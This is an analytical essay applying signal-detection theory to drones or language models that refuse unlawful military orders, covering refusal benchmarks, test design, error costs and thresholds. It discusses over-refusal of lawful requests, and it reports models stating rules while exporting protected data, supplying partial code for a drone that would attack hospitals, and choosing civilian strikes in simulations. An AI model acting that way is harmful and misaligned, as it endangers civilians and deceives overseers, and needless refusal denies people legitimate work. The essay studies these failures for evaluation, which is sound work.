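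Both studies measured refusals of legitimate military requests, but one found rates as high as 98.2% and the other found none above 1.7%. Differences between the models do not explain this gap, because some models were tested in both studies. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' queries and none of the doctrinal questions. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest refusal rate of any public model on the veterans' queries, but the second-highest rate on the doctrinal questions, behind Qwen 3 Next 80B.

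The refusal rates differ mostly because of how the researchers chose their material. FitzGerald and colleagues wanted queries that current models were likely to refuse. Johns and colleagues removed violence from their questions by hand so that it would not trigger the models' safety filters. They also offered three answers and counted anything other than A, B or C as a refusal. This format probably lowers the refusal rate by itself, since Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found that two small models almost never refused multiple-choice questions, including ones they usually refused in open form.

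Modest changes of wording can affect how often a model refuses. Command R+ refused 80.8% of the veterans' queries, but only 30.1% of 1,500 variations on them that three language models had written.

Neither 98.2% nor 1.7% is the false-refusal rate an army would see. If, to use invented figures, 5% of lawful orders sounded as alarming as the veterans' queries, and a machine refused 90% of those and 1% of the rest, its overall false-refusal rate would be 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 5.5%. Calculating this rate for a real machine requires knowing how common lawful orders that sound alarming are, which neither study set out to measure.

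An evaluator also cannot get an operating point by taking one rate from each study. GPT-4o refused 318 of the 322 unlawful prompts and none of the 519 doctrinal questions. Together, these rates would give a d' above 5, after a correction for the rate of zero (explained below), and GPT-4o would look almost perfect. But FitzGerald and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, and if it refused their queries as often as GPT-5 Mini did, the same hit rate would give a d' of about 0.6.

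### Questions are not orders

All three studies put questions or requests for information to a language model, whereas a commander gives a drone an order. One of Mavi and colleagues' prompts was a question about whether "we" can flog prisoners to deter others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that this is not permitted and explained why. Mavi and colleagues count that reply as a refusal, although it is also the correct answer to the question. Similarly, picking the right option in *ARMOR 2025* shows that a model can identify a rule, not that it would apply the rule when ordered to break it. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test with 136 military scenarios, also found that how often a model refuses is separate from how well its answers comply with the law.

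A model's words and actions may also conflict. *Mind the GAP* (2026), by Cartagena and Teixeira, describes a model that wrote that it must follow data protection protocols while using its tools to fetch and export the protected data. Someone can filter or ignore harmful text, but an action may be irreversible once the model takes it. In Mavi and colleagues' study, one prompt asked for a drone program that would find and attack hospitals. The models objected, but some supplied partial code anyway.

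*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and presented matching requests to five models with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in conversation, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe action when the model had tools. The models were small and medium-sized and were doing office work, so the percentages would not carry over to a weapon. But a hit rate measured in conversation can be much higher than the hit rate for actions.

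Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, makes a different objection to Mavi and colleagues' approach. He argues that refusing explicit violations helps but may not be enough, because the legality of many decisions in real conflicts is less clear. He ran 90 simulated crises, each with copies of one model playing six imaginary countries for 14 turns. On each turn a country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to strikes on military bases, bridges and hospitals. LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth.

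GPT-4o had refused almost 99% of the explicitly unlawful prompts. The comparison is suggestive, but the models chose the civilian strikes from a menu and nobody ordered them, so the strikes are not misses in signal detection theory. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. A hospital on a list of targets is also hardly a grey zone. His results therefore support a slightly different point from the one he argues, that a model can refuse to discuss a war crime and still choose one when it appears as an ordinary option.

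The model from the first section can illustrate the argument about grey zones. In this example with invented scores, a machine with B's threshold of 1.64 receives two kinds of unlawful order. Explicit ones, such as an order to shoot prisoners, have an average score of 4. Those that look routine, such as an order based on an old target record, have an average score of 1.5. The machine refuses 99% of the explicit orders, 44% of the routine-looking ones and 5% of lawful orders. If it were tested only on explicit orders, it would appear excellent, even though it would carry out most orders like the one at Minab.

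### Matched orders

A better test starts with pairs of orders that are as similar as possible, except that one is lawful and the other is not. For the building beside the naval base, both orders could use the same words and come with the same target record, but the drone's camera would show the outlines of a playground in the first version and parking bays in the second. If the machine refuses the first order and carries out the second, it can only have responded to the evidence that makes the first one unlawful.

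Researchers have built such pairs for other kinds of action. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of models that use tools, pairs a request to pay an authorised invoice with a request to pay a bribe. Zhang and colleagues also matched their harmful and harmless requests by theme, so that a model could not do well just by refusing a whole subject.

Matching the facts does not fully solve the problem of wording, though. If every unlawful order in a test mentions children and no lawful order does, a machine could score well by searching for the word. Evaluators can prevent this by writing each pair twice. One version sounds alarming, for example because the lawful order is to destroy an abandoned school that enemy soldiers now use as an ammunition store. The other sounds bland, for example because the unlawful order merely says "strike building 14" and building 14 is a school. Suppose that half of the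 orders in machine A's test sounded alarming and half sounded bland, and that its errors fell like this (again, the figures are invented):

| Wording | Unlawful orders refused | Lawful orders refused |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Bland | 45 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| All | 95 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

All the wrongful compliances occur with blandly worded orders, and nearly all the wrongful refusals occur with alarmingly worded ones. A commander could notice this within weeks and learn to word orders blandly.

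The test also needs to be realistically difficult. Mavi and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts are straightforward and that real misuse is often more complicated. Evaluators should still include explicit orders, because a machine that fails on them should go no further, but they should report those results separately. For the other cases, they could start from records of past strikes and near misses, including the stale data and cloudy pictures. They should give the machine only the information it would have had at the time.

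Evaluators need two collections of lawful orders. A random sample of ordinary orders gives the false-refusal rate that commanders would experience. A collection of difficult orders, like the veterans' queries, is better for finding out what goes wrong because it produces many more errors to study. A single rate calculated from both would not describe either collection. Outsiders also need to be able to check the labels, since lawyers disagree about some orders. FitzGerald and colleagues keep the veterans' queries private for national security reasons and offer audits only to members of the US military and civil servants, so other readers have to trust that every query is legitimate.

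### Counting what the machine does

A machine may do something other than obey or refuse an order. It may deflect, which for a drone could mean circling until its fuel runs low without rejecting the order. It may defer to a human. It may also fail, for instance because it cannot find the target.

Ignoring deflections can make the model that answers fewer queries seem more useful to a soldier. The Chinese model MiniMax M2 answered 8.7% of the veterans' queries and GPT-4.1 answered 12.5%, even though MiniMax M2 refused fewer, 69.7% against 87.3%. MiniMax M2 also deflected 21.3% of the queries, while GPT-4.1 deflected none. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026), a study of requests for help in breaking unjust or absurd rules, also records deflections separately from hard refusals.

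In Gondil (2026), *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, models predicted whether they would refuse a request and then received the request in a fresh conversation. GPT-5.2's predictions were 88.9% accurate when partial refusals counted as refusals, but only 56.8% when they did not. Llama 3.1 405B scored about 80% either way, so the definition of a refusal determined which model predicted more accurately. Some studies avoid this problem by using only two categories. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, for example, treats every reply that is not a refusal as a "no", including any deflections.

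Deflections are hard to score. If the order is unlawful, circling until the fuel runs low keeps the bomb off the school, so calling it wrongful compliance seems too harsh. But the commander may never learn that anything was wrong and may send another aircraft. If the order is lawful, the barracks is not bombed, and to the commander the result is much like a refusal. Evaluators could calculate H and FA twice, once counting deflections as refusals and once not, and publish the separate counts so that readers can see how much this choice affects the results. Deferrals also need their own column, because what happens after one depends on the human who receives it.

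A drone that spares a school because its bomb release has jammed has not refused an order, so tests need to separate refusal from failure. Command R 7B, one of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, used a tool in response to only 11% of harmful requests, mostly because it was reluctant or unable to use tools. It used them for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B, and every time it used a tool for a harmful request, the use was unsafe. *Lumen-bench* checks whether a model can complete the harmless half of each pair. Models did so in 2,733 of 3,300 cases, and in 271 of those they also carried out the harmful half. Leaving out the cases where a model could not do the harmless task stops incompetence from raising the hit rate.

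Evaluators also need a way to classify each response. FitzGerald and colleagues first used a language model as the judge, but it often marked full answers as refusals, typically because the violent content triggered its own safety training. They then had a program search for phrases such as "I can't" and passed only the replies containing one to the judge. This worked better, although a deflection without any of the listed phrases would now count as an answer. With orders, evaluators can avoid much of this trouble by running the machine in a simulator and recording whether it sends the command to release the weapon. Gupta and colleagues did something similar for office tools, using fixed rules to inspect each action. The rules raised false alarms on 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

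### Rates of zero and one

In the test of wording, machine A refused all 50 of the alarming unlawful orders, so its hit rate was 1. The formula for d' then gives no finite value, because no point on the bell curve has the whole area to its left, so z(1) is infinite. The same happens when a machine refuses no lawful orders and FA is 0.

A common remedy is the log-linear correction, in which the evaluator adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of orders:

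H = (unlawful orders refused + 0.5) / (unlawful orders + 1)

FA = (lawful orders refused + 0.5) / (lawful orders + 1)

For the alarming orders, H becomes 50.5/51 = 0.990 and FA becomes 18.5/51 = 0.363. The evaluator should correct every rate in a comparison this way, including those that are not 0 or 1, so that all the machines get the same treatment. For machine A the results are:

| Wording | Corrected H | Corrected FA | d' | c |
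|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 0.990 | 0.363 | 2.68 | −0.99 |
| Bland | 0.892 | 0.049 | 2.89 | +0.21 |
| All | 0.946 | 0.203 | 2.43 | −0.39 |

Wording mainly changes the machine's criterion and has little effect on how well it discriminates. The machine refuses alarmingly worded orders readily and needs more evidence to refuse blandly worded ones. Measured discrimination is lower on the whole test than on either half, because combining orders judged by two different thresholds understates the machine's ability to discriminate. The more urgent task is to stop an order's tone from affecting the decision, but an engineer who saw only the bottom row might try to improve the machine's understanding of the law instead.

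The correction makes the calculation possible but adds no evidence, so a machine that makes no errors gets a higher d' on a longer test. Its d' is 4.67 if the test has 50 orders of each kind and 5.92 if it has 322 of each. Small counts also make d' unstable. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Mistral-7B refused one harmless request, and its corrected d' is 1.87. It would have been 2.28 with no such refusals and 1.66 with two.

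### How many orders are enough

Machine A's hit rate of 0.95 comes from 100 orders, and another 100 would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. A's interval is 89% to 98% for the hit rate and 13% to 29% for the false-refusal rate.

The uncertainty in d' combines the two. If n is the number of orders of each kind and φ is the height of the bell curve at a given point, the standard error of d' is approximately the square root of

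H(1 − H) / [n φ(z(H))²] + FA(1 − FA) / [n φ(z(FA))²]

With A's uncorrected rates, the first term is 0.045 and the second is 0.020, so the standard error of d' is about 0.26. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side, from 2.0 to 3.0. The criterion has half the standard error of d', so its interval runs from −0.65 to −0.15. This test is large enough to show that A and B have different thresholds. But it could not reliably separate A from a machine with a d' of 2.0, because d' estimates from two tests of this size can easily differ by 0.5 by chance. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many orders.

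Rare errors are even harder to measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all 322 of Mavi and colleagues' unlawful prompts, so its observed miss rate was zero. If the true miss rate were p, the probability of no misses in 322 independent trials would be (1 − p)³²², which equals 0.05 when p = 0.0093. A perfect score on 322 prompts is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate as high as about 0.9%. A machine with that miss rate would have about a 61% chance of carrying out at least one of 100 unlawful orders. GPT-4o's four misses are too few to show that it is worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Mistral Large's 36 are enough.

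A convenient approximation is that after n trials without an error, the upper limit is about 3/n. An army that wants evidence of a very low miss rate therefore needs a very large test, and a single miss makes it larger:

| Miss rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Unlawful orders needed, with no misses | Unlawful orders needed, with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
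| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Evaluators have to write most of the unlawful orders themselves, because waiting for them to arise in the field would take too long. If one order in a hundred is unlawful, an army would have to issue about 300,000 orders to produce 3,000 unlawful ones, and lawyers would have to check them all. Evaluators can safely use equal numbers of lawful and unlawful orders, because H is calculated only from the unlawful orders and FA only from the lawful ones.

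The calculation that gives 3,000 assumes that the trials are independent, which they would not be if a language model produced them by rewording a few dozen scenarios. If a machine fails to notice that one building is a school, it will probably fail on most rewordings of the same order. Gupta and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole groups of related prompts when they calculated their intervals. *Lumen-bench* resamples whole models, because its researchers wanted to generalise across models. In one of its analyses, models carried out 11.2% of the harmful actions in 2,323 pairs, with an interval from 5.0% to 18.5%. Treating the pairs as independent would have given an interval of roughly 10% to 12.5%, which is much too narrow.

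For a single machine, the groups that matter are the scenarios. If each scenario has m wordings, and results for any two wordings have correlation r, then n orders are equivalent to only about n / [1 + (m − 1)r] independent ones. With 30 scenarios, 100 wordings of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 orders are equivalent to about 59 independent ones. A machine that refused all 3,000 could still have a miss rate of 5%.

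## Choosing the operating point

Machine A refuses more readily than machine B but discriminates no better between lawful and unlawful orders. Which one an army should use depends on the relative harm of obeying an unlawful order and refusing a lawful one, and on the share of orders that are unlawful (the base rate).

### The cheapest threshold

Take one wrongful refusal as the unit of cost, and let R be the cost ratio, so that one wrongful compliance costs R units. Suppose that, given its score, an order has a probability q of being unlawful. Carrying it out has an expected cost of qR, and refusing it has an expected cost of 1 − q. Refusing is cheaper when qR > 1 − q, which is the same as

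q > 1/(R + 1)

With a cost ratio of 20, the machine should refuse any order that has more than a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of being unlawful.

The probability q depends on both the score and the base rate p. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an order is unlawful, once the score is known, equal the odds beforehand, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio L. This is the height of the unlawful orders' curve at that score divided by the height of the lawful orders' curve. Putting this into the inequality gives the rule that minimises expected cost:

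refuse when L > β, where β = [(1 − p)/p] / R

For two bell curves of equal spread, the likelihood ratio at a score x is exp(d'x − d'²/2). Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the threshold:

k = d'/2 + ln(β)/d'

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the general rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. They also say that anyone who cannot estimate each cost separately can use the ratio instead.

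Each cost in the ratio is the cost of judging an order wrongly minus the cost of judging the same order correctly. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) illustrates this with American estimates for lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159 and a detected one $4,361, so missing it added $1,798. A false alarm cost $168 and a correct all-clear $63, a difference of $105. The cost ratio was therefore about 17.

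A wrongful refusal by the drone may only delay the attack by an hour if another aircraft can destroy the barracks later. Likewise, if the commander would send another aircraft to bomb the school, the drone's wrongful compliance adds no deaths, and a ratio that counted only deaths would fall towards zero. Designers who think the drone should still refuse have to count taking part in a crime as a harm in itself.

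Suppose an army gives its drones 10,000 orders, of which 100 are unlawful, and the drones have a d' of 2.5, almost the same as that of machines A and B. (These figures, and the cost ratios below, are invented for illustration.) The base rate of unlawful orders is 1%, so β = 99/R.

| Cost ratio | β | Threshold k | Unlawful orders refused, of 100 | Lawful orders refused, of 9,900 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
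| 5 | 19.8 | 2.44 | 52 | 72 | 311 |
| 20 | 4.95 | 1.89 | 73 | 291 | 833 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 90 | 1,053 | 2,102 |

At a ratio of 20, the drones carry out about 27 unlawful orders, which count as 542 units, and refuse 291 lawful orders, which brings the total to 833. The total would be 2,000 if the drones could not refuse at all. It would be 1,257 at a threshold of 1.25, halfway between the two averages, because the drones would refuse over a thousand lawful orders.

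The army does not need to know the ratio precisely. The threshold k depends on the ratio's logarithm, so doubling the ratio lowers k by only 0.28, and total cost changes slowly near its minimum. If the true ratio is 20 and the engineers use 10 or 40, total cost rises by less than 10%.

### The effect of the base rate

Landy describes airport baggage screening as a job in which the consequences of errors and the base rate favor different thresholds. Missing a bomb is disastrous, which is a reason to search a bag on slight evidence, but almost no bags contain bombs, which is a reason to require strong evidence. Refusing orders involves a similar conflict. In the main example, a harm ratio of 20 would by itself put the threshold at 0.05, and the rarity of unlawful orders raises it to 1.89.

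Here is the same machine with the same cost ratio of 20 in three armies that differ only in how many of their orders are unlawful:

| Unlawful orders in 10,000 | Cheapest threshold | Unlawful orders refused | Lawful orders refused | Total cost | Total cost if k stays at 1.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.81 | 4 | 24 | 149 | 348 |
| 100 | 1.89 | 73 | 291 | 833 | 833 |
| 500 | 1.23 | 449 | 1,040 | 2,059 | 2,988 |

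In the top row, only 10 orders are unlawful, and the threshold with the lowest total cost lets 6 of them through. If the army keeps the old threshold of 1.89, the drones refuse 7 of the unlawful orders but also 294 lawful ones. The total cost is then 348, compared with 200 for drones that obey every order, so by the army's own reckoning, removing the ability to refuse would be better than keeping the old threshold.

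Kaivanto and Steel show how far the base rate can move the threshold, using a hypothetical tuberculosis test with fixed costs and real prevalence figures. The best threshold gives a false alarm for about 2% of healthy people in the United States and for 78% in Lusaka province, Zambia, where the disease was about 17 times as common. They call the base rate a much more powerful lever than the costs, partly because a change in the base rate p affects both the numerator and the denominator of (1 − p)/p. When unlawful orders are rare, though, 1 − p stays close to 1, so dividing the base rate by ten moves the threshold almost exactly as far as dividing the cost ratio by ten. The base rate matters more in practice mainly because it can vary so much between places.

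Using one threshold where base rates differ also raises an ethical problem. Brazilian and American prisoners have much higher rates of tuberculosis than the general population, and Kaivanto and Steel argue that testing them with the general population's threshold can amount to placing a lower value on their lives. The same could happen to civilians. Suppose an army considers a wrongful compliance 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and uses a threshold of 1.89 both in a theatre where 1% of orders are unlawful and in one where 5% are. In the second theatre, that threshold is optimal only if a wrongful compliance is 3.8 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Civilians there would get less protection than they would under the army's own valuation.

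### Why most refusals are wrong

In the main example, the drones refuse 364 orders, and 73 of those refusals (20%) are correct. With 10 unlawful orders in 10,000 and the threshold that minimizes expected loss, about 13% are correct. These shares are low because lawful orders are far more common than unlawful ones, not because the drones are malfunctioning. In the main example, they refuse 73% of the 100 unlawful orders and only 2.9% of the 9,900 lawful ones, which makes 73 correct refusals and 291 wrong ones.

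Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, derives the general limit for tools that predict which defendants will commit violence before trial. The share of flags that are correct depends only on the base rate and on H/FA, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. At a base rate of 1%, H/FA must be at least 99 for half the flags to be correct, and at least 891 for nine in ten. The drones have an H/FA of about 25. Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores to match observed frequencies would not help, because it does not change how the orders are ranked.

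An army could insist that refusals be right at least half the time. A threshold of 2.60 would achieve this, but the drones would then refuse only 46 of the 100 unlawful orders. That threshold is the best choice only if bombing a school is about 3.4 times as bad as sparing a barracks, and few people would accept a ratio that low. The ratio is itself one reason for the wrong refusals, because at 20 the machine should refuse even orders that are 95% likely to be lawful.

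Detectors built with current AI have the same difficulty. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for false citations, estimates that only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct if 2% of citations were false. It also finds that more aggressive models do worse. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, 13% of an ensemble's alerts would be correct at a base rate of 1%, compared with 57% for one detector on its own, because the single detector raised far fewer false alarms.

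A commander is likely to notice the wrong refusals long before the right ones. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a security officer who receives 100 false alarms and two real ones a day, and expected that the officer would stop caring when the alarm went off. This was his opinion, but later experiments give it some support. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers often set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, and the resulting false alarms can lower operators' trust and make them respond more slowly or less often. But in one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable.

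These studies concern alarms, which people can ignore, but a commander cannot ignore a drone that will not drop its bomb. A commander who distrusted the drone would probably respond in other ways, such as giving the job to an aircraft that never refuses or pressing the engineers to raise the threshold. Either response would prevent some of the 73 correct refusals.

How the machine presents a refusal may matter as much as how often its refusals are right. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that people lose trust in volcano warnings most when they take them as yes-or-no predictions, and suggests presenting them as signs of raised risk. Similarly, a drone whose refusals are wrong four times out of five could report "a one in five chance that this building is a school", which makes it much clearer why it stopped. But that probability has to take into account the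 base rate, which the army may not know.

### When the costs or the base rate are unknown

The base rate of unlawful orders is hard to estimate because lawyers' labelling mistakes can easily outnumber such orders. There are several ways to choose a threshold without knowing this rate.

The Neyman-Pearson approach caps one error rate and minimises the other. If the army will tolerate wrongful refusal of 1% of lawful orders, the threshold is 2.33, and the drones refuse 99 lawful orders and catch 57 unlawful ones. No other rule using the same scores can catch more within that cap. A different rule that refused the same share of lawful orders would have to stop refusing orders at some scores with a likelihood ratio above the cut-off and start refusing orders at others below it. The first group of scores contains more unlawful orders per lawful order than the second, so the rule would catch fewer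 unlawful orders.

*A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* (Efendi, Dulek and colleagues, 2026) presents this approach for cases where the base rate is unknown. The approach doesn't need a cost ratio either. Engineers can find the threshold using only the distribution of scores for lawful orders, which are plentiful. But somebody has to justify the cap, and its consequences depend on which error it limits. Capping wrongful compliance at 5% instead would make the drones refuse about 1,940 lawful orders.

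A minimax planner assumes that the losses from each type of error are known and prepares for the worst possible base rate. The expected loss per order is pR(1 − H) + (1 − p)FA. As the base rate p goes from 0 to 1, this changes linearly from FA to R(1 − H), so the worst case is the larger of those two values. The planner minimizes it by choosing the threshold that makes them equal. With d' = 2.5 and a loss ratio R of 20, that threshold is about 0.39, where the drones miss 1.7% of unlawful orders and refuse 35% of lawful ones.

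That threshold would minimize expected loss if 30% of orders were unlawful. If the real figure is 1%, the expected loss is about 3,480, which is worse than never refusing. Minimax makes sense against an opponent who can choose the base rate, for instance by taking over the command link and sending unlawful orders. It is far too pessimistic for an ordinary army, although planners can make it less so by ruling out base rates they are sure are too high.

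A more modest method is to write down plausible ranges and see which thresholds remain defensible. Suppose the planners believe that between 0.3% and 3% of orders are unlawful and that the cost ratio is between 10 and 50. The optimal threshold then lies between 1.08 and 2.65. Under every combination of values in those ranges, a threshold below 1.08 makes the drones refuse too readily, and one above 2.65 makes them too reluctant to refuse. If the planners also insist that the drones must never do worse than drones that obey every order, the threshold has to be at least 2.05, which leaves a range of 2.05 to 2.65.

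This method assumes that the true values lie inside the planners' ranges, and it does not yield a single number. The extra condition can also increase the loss. If 3% of orders are unlawful and the ratio is 50, a threshold of 2.05 gives a loss of about 5,090, twice that of the best threshold. Planners who worry more about the dirty war than the clean one might drop the condition and accept that the drones would be a nuisance in a clean war.

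If a minimum hit rate and a maximum false-alarm rate are guaranteed, a lower limit on the base rate also sets a minimum share of refusals that are right. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for alarms that predict robot failures. If the drones refuse at least 73% of unlawful orders and at most 3% of lawful ones, and at least 0.5% of orders are unlawful, then at least about 11% of refusals are right.

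### Whether lives, missions and legality can share a scale

Many people would reject the cost ratio. Dead children, a failed mission and a breach of the law seem too different to measure in one unit, and an officer may reasonably decline to say how many spared barracks equal one bombed school. Doctors and health officials face a milder version of this question, and Herzog (2016) observes in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* that they are often unable or unwilling to state the ratio of benefits to harms behind their decisions, or are unaware of it.

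The usual reply is that any threshold implies a ratio, R. Solving the rule for R gives R = [(1 − p)/p] / β. At a base rate of 1%, machine A's threshold is optimal if R is about 270, and machine B's if it is about 36. An officer who chooses B over A is acting as though a wrongful compliance were 36 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, even if the officer thinks such comparisons are meaningless.

Someone who sets a threshold does not necessarily endorse the values it implies. Kaivanto and Steel describe these values as a rational reconstruction, meaning that they would justify the threshold but need not have led anyone to choose it. An engineer may have copied the number from an older system. Calculating the implied values also requires a base rate. The 1% cap on wrongful refusals implies a cost ratio of 6.7 if one order in a hundred is unlawful, but 68 if it is one in a thousand. Someone who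 sets the cap without knowing the base rate has not endorsed either ratio.

A better argument for using a ratio is that inconsistent thresholds cause avoidable errors. Suppose two engineers who refuse to discuss the relative harm of the two kinds of error each set up half of the drones, one with a threshold of 1.39 and the other with 2.39. Together, the drones catch about 71 of the 100 unlawful orders and wrongly refuse 449 lawful ones. A single threshold of 1.96 would catch just as many and wrongly refuse only 247, so it is better however the two errors are weighed. Abraham Wald proved a general result of this kind, which TU Berlin's *The Bayes Decision Rule* summarises. Under mild conditions, if no other rule does at least as well as a given decision rule in every case and better in some, then that decision rule minimises expected loss for some set of base rates.

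Choosing a threshold commits someone to the expected numbers of errors, but not to the view that a school is worth 20 barracks. Planners may find it easier to discuss those numbers directly. In the main example, moving from the first row of the table to the second prevents 21 more wrongful compliances but adds 219 wrongful refusals, about 11 for each compliance prevented. Moving from the second row to the third prevents 17 more but adds 762 refusals, about 46 for each. An officer who would accept the first trade but not the second considers one wrongful compliance as bad as somewhere between 11 and 46 wrongful refusals. The proportionality test in military law already requires comparisons like this.

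A more practical weakness is that the harm from each kind of error varies from order to order. Wrongly refusing to bomb a supply depot may do very little harm, while wrongly refusing to shoot down a missile heading for a city could lead to thousands of deaths. A single ratio of 20 averages over such cases. Using a separate ratio for each type of mission would reduce the overall harm, and the drone would then need much stronger evidence before it refused to intercept the missile.

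Absolute prohibitions do not fit the rule if they mean that carrying out an unlawful order has an infinite cost. As R grows, the threshold falls without limit and the drones refuse more orders. At R = 1,000 they refuse 37% of lawful orders and still carry out one or two unlawful ones. At R = 1,000,000 they refuse over 99% of lawful orders. If R were infinite, they would refuse every order, since no order is certain to be lawful.

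People who believe in absolute prohibitions may mean only that nobody should ever knowingly do the forbidden thing. Designers can build that in as a separate rule, for example that the machine refuses any order to torture a prisoner, whatever the military advantage. The machine still has to recognise which orders are orders to torture, and that requires a threshold too.

Alternatively, the designers could set a maximum tolerable risk, such as refusing any order with more than a 0.1% chance of hitting a school. This is equivalent to a cost ratio of 999, so it no longer treats the cost as infinite. The risks also add up, so a prohibition applied to each order separately can allow a campaign that is more likely than not to violate it. If a commander gives 1,000 orders that each carry an independent 0.09% risk, the machine permits them all, and the chance of hitting at least one school is 59%.

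### One threshold in thousands of machines

Soldiers differ in what they notice and in how readily they refuse, but copies of one program give the same answer when they receive the same evidence.

Suppose an army orders a strike on each of ten schools because of one database error. The table compares ten human crews who judge independently with ten identical drones that have identical evidence. Each crew and each drone has the hit rate and false-refusal rate from the main example. The last two rows show the case where the targets really are barracks.

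| | Independent crews | Identical drones |
|---|---|---|
| Schools bombed, on average | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Chance that at least one refuses to bomb a school | over 99.99% | 73% |
| Chance that all ten schools are bombed | 0.0002% | 27% |
| Chance that at least one refuses to bomb a barracks | 26% | 2.9% |
| Chance that all ten refuse to bomb the barracks | almost zero | 2.9% |

The cost-minimising rule would give the crews and the drones the same threshold, because it adds up expected costs one order at a time and the average number of bombed schools is the same. Correlation does not change that sum, but it matters when the costs do not simply add. If one crew's refusal would make headquarters check the database, the independent crews would almost certainly expose the error, while the drones would fail to expose it more than a quarter of the time. But an attack on barracks that needs all ten aircraft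 would fail 26% of the time with the crews and 2.9% of the time with the drones.

Both columns are extremes. Real drones would see their targets from different angles, and soldiers' refusals are not fully independent because soldiers share training, officers and rumours. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) makes the related point that whether AI models agree "too much" depends on what one assumes independence looks like.

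Experiments with language models suggest that copies are nearer to the right-hand column. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of forecasters running on the same model correlated at 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different models reduced the correlation to 0.40, which made ten equivalent to about 2.2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An army that bought the best drone software from several suppliers might therefore get less variety than it hoped for.

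Thresholds would probably vary somewhat. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents abstain when they should, found that models from the same company tend to have similar thresholds. Anthropic's models were close to neutral, while Google's required more evidence before abstaining.

An army could also deliberately give its drones different thresholds. If half of the ten drones had a threshold of 1.39 and half 2.39, the chance that at least one would refuse to bomb a school would rise from 73% to 87%, even if all ten had identical evidence. But, as with the two engineers, splitting the thresholds would make overall performance worse, increasing the weighted total of errors over the 10,000 orders from 833 to 1,039. It is worthwhile only if somebody investigates when some drones refuse and others do not.

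Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are less worried about relying on a single algorithm, at least in hiring, their main example. They accept that it loses the "wisdom of crowds", but think that combining several algorithms into one could recover this, if practical. They also point out that faults may be easier to find when every decision comes from the same system. This applies to drones as well. Once engineers discover that the software overlooks playgrounds, they can correct every copy, which is much harder with ten thousand soldiers.

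A threshold chosen for one version of a model may not suit the next. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports that when researchers kept a model's threshold after further training, false rejections rose from 1.7% to about 13%. Choosing the threshold again for the new version removed the increase. If an army updated all of its drones without this step, they could all start refusing several times as many lawful orders at once.

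## Moving the threshold

If the drone's software computes a score and compares it with a threshold k, an engineer can move the threshold by simply editing k. A language model that reads orders usually has no such number. How readily it refuses depends on its training, its instructions and any filters around it, and an engineer can only infer the threshold from how often it refuses each kind of order.

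People can therefore easily mistake a new threshold for an improvement. Suppose the manufacturer of machine A announces that it has "fixed over-refusal". In this example, also invented, the new version refuses 5 of 100 lawful orders and the old one refused 20. Whether the new version is better depends on how many unlawful orders it refuses. The old version refused 95 of 100, with a d' of 2.49 and a c of −0.40.

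| Unlawful orders the new version refuses, of 100 | d' | c | Compared with the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 3.29 | 0.00 | Better discrimination, no extra misses |
| 90 | 2.93 | +0.18 | Better discrimination, but twice as many misses |
| 80 | 2.49 | +0.40 | Same discrimination, higher threshold (machine B) |
| 65 | 2.03 | +0.63 | Worse discrimination |

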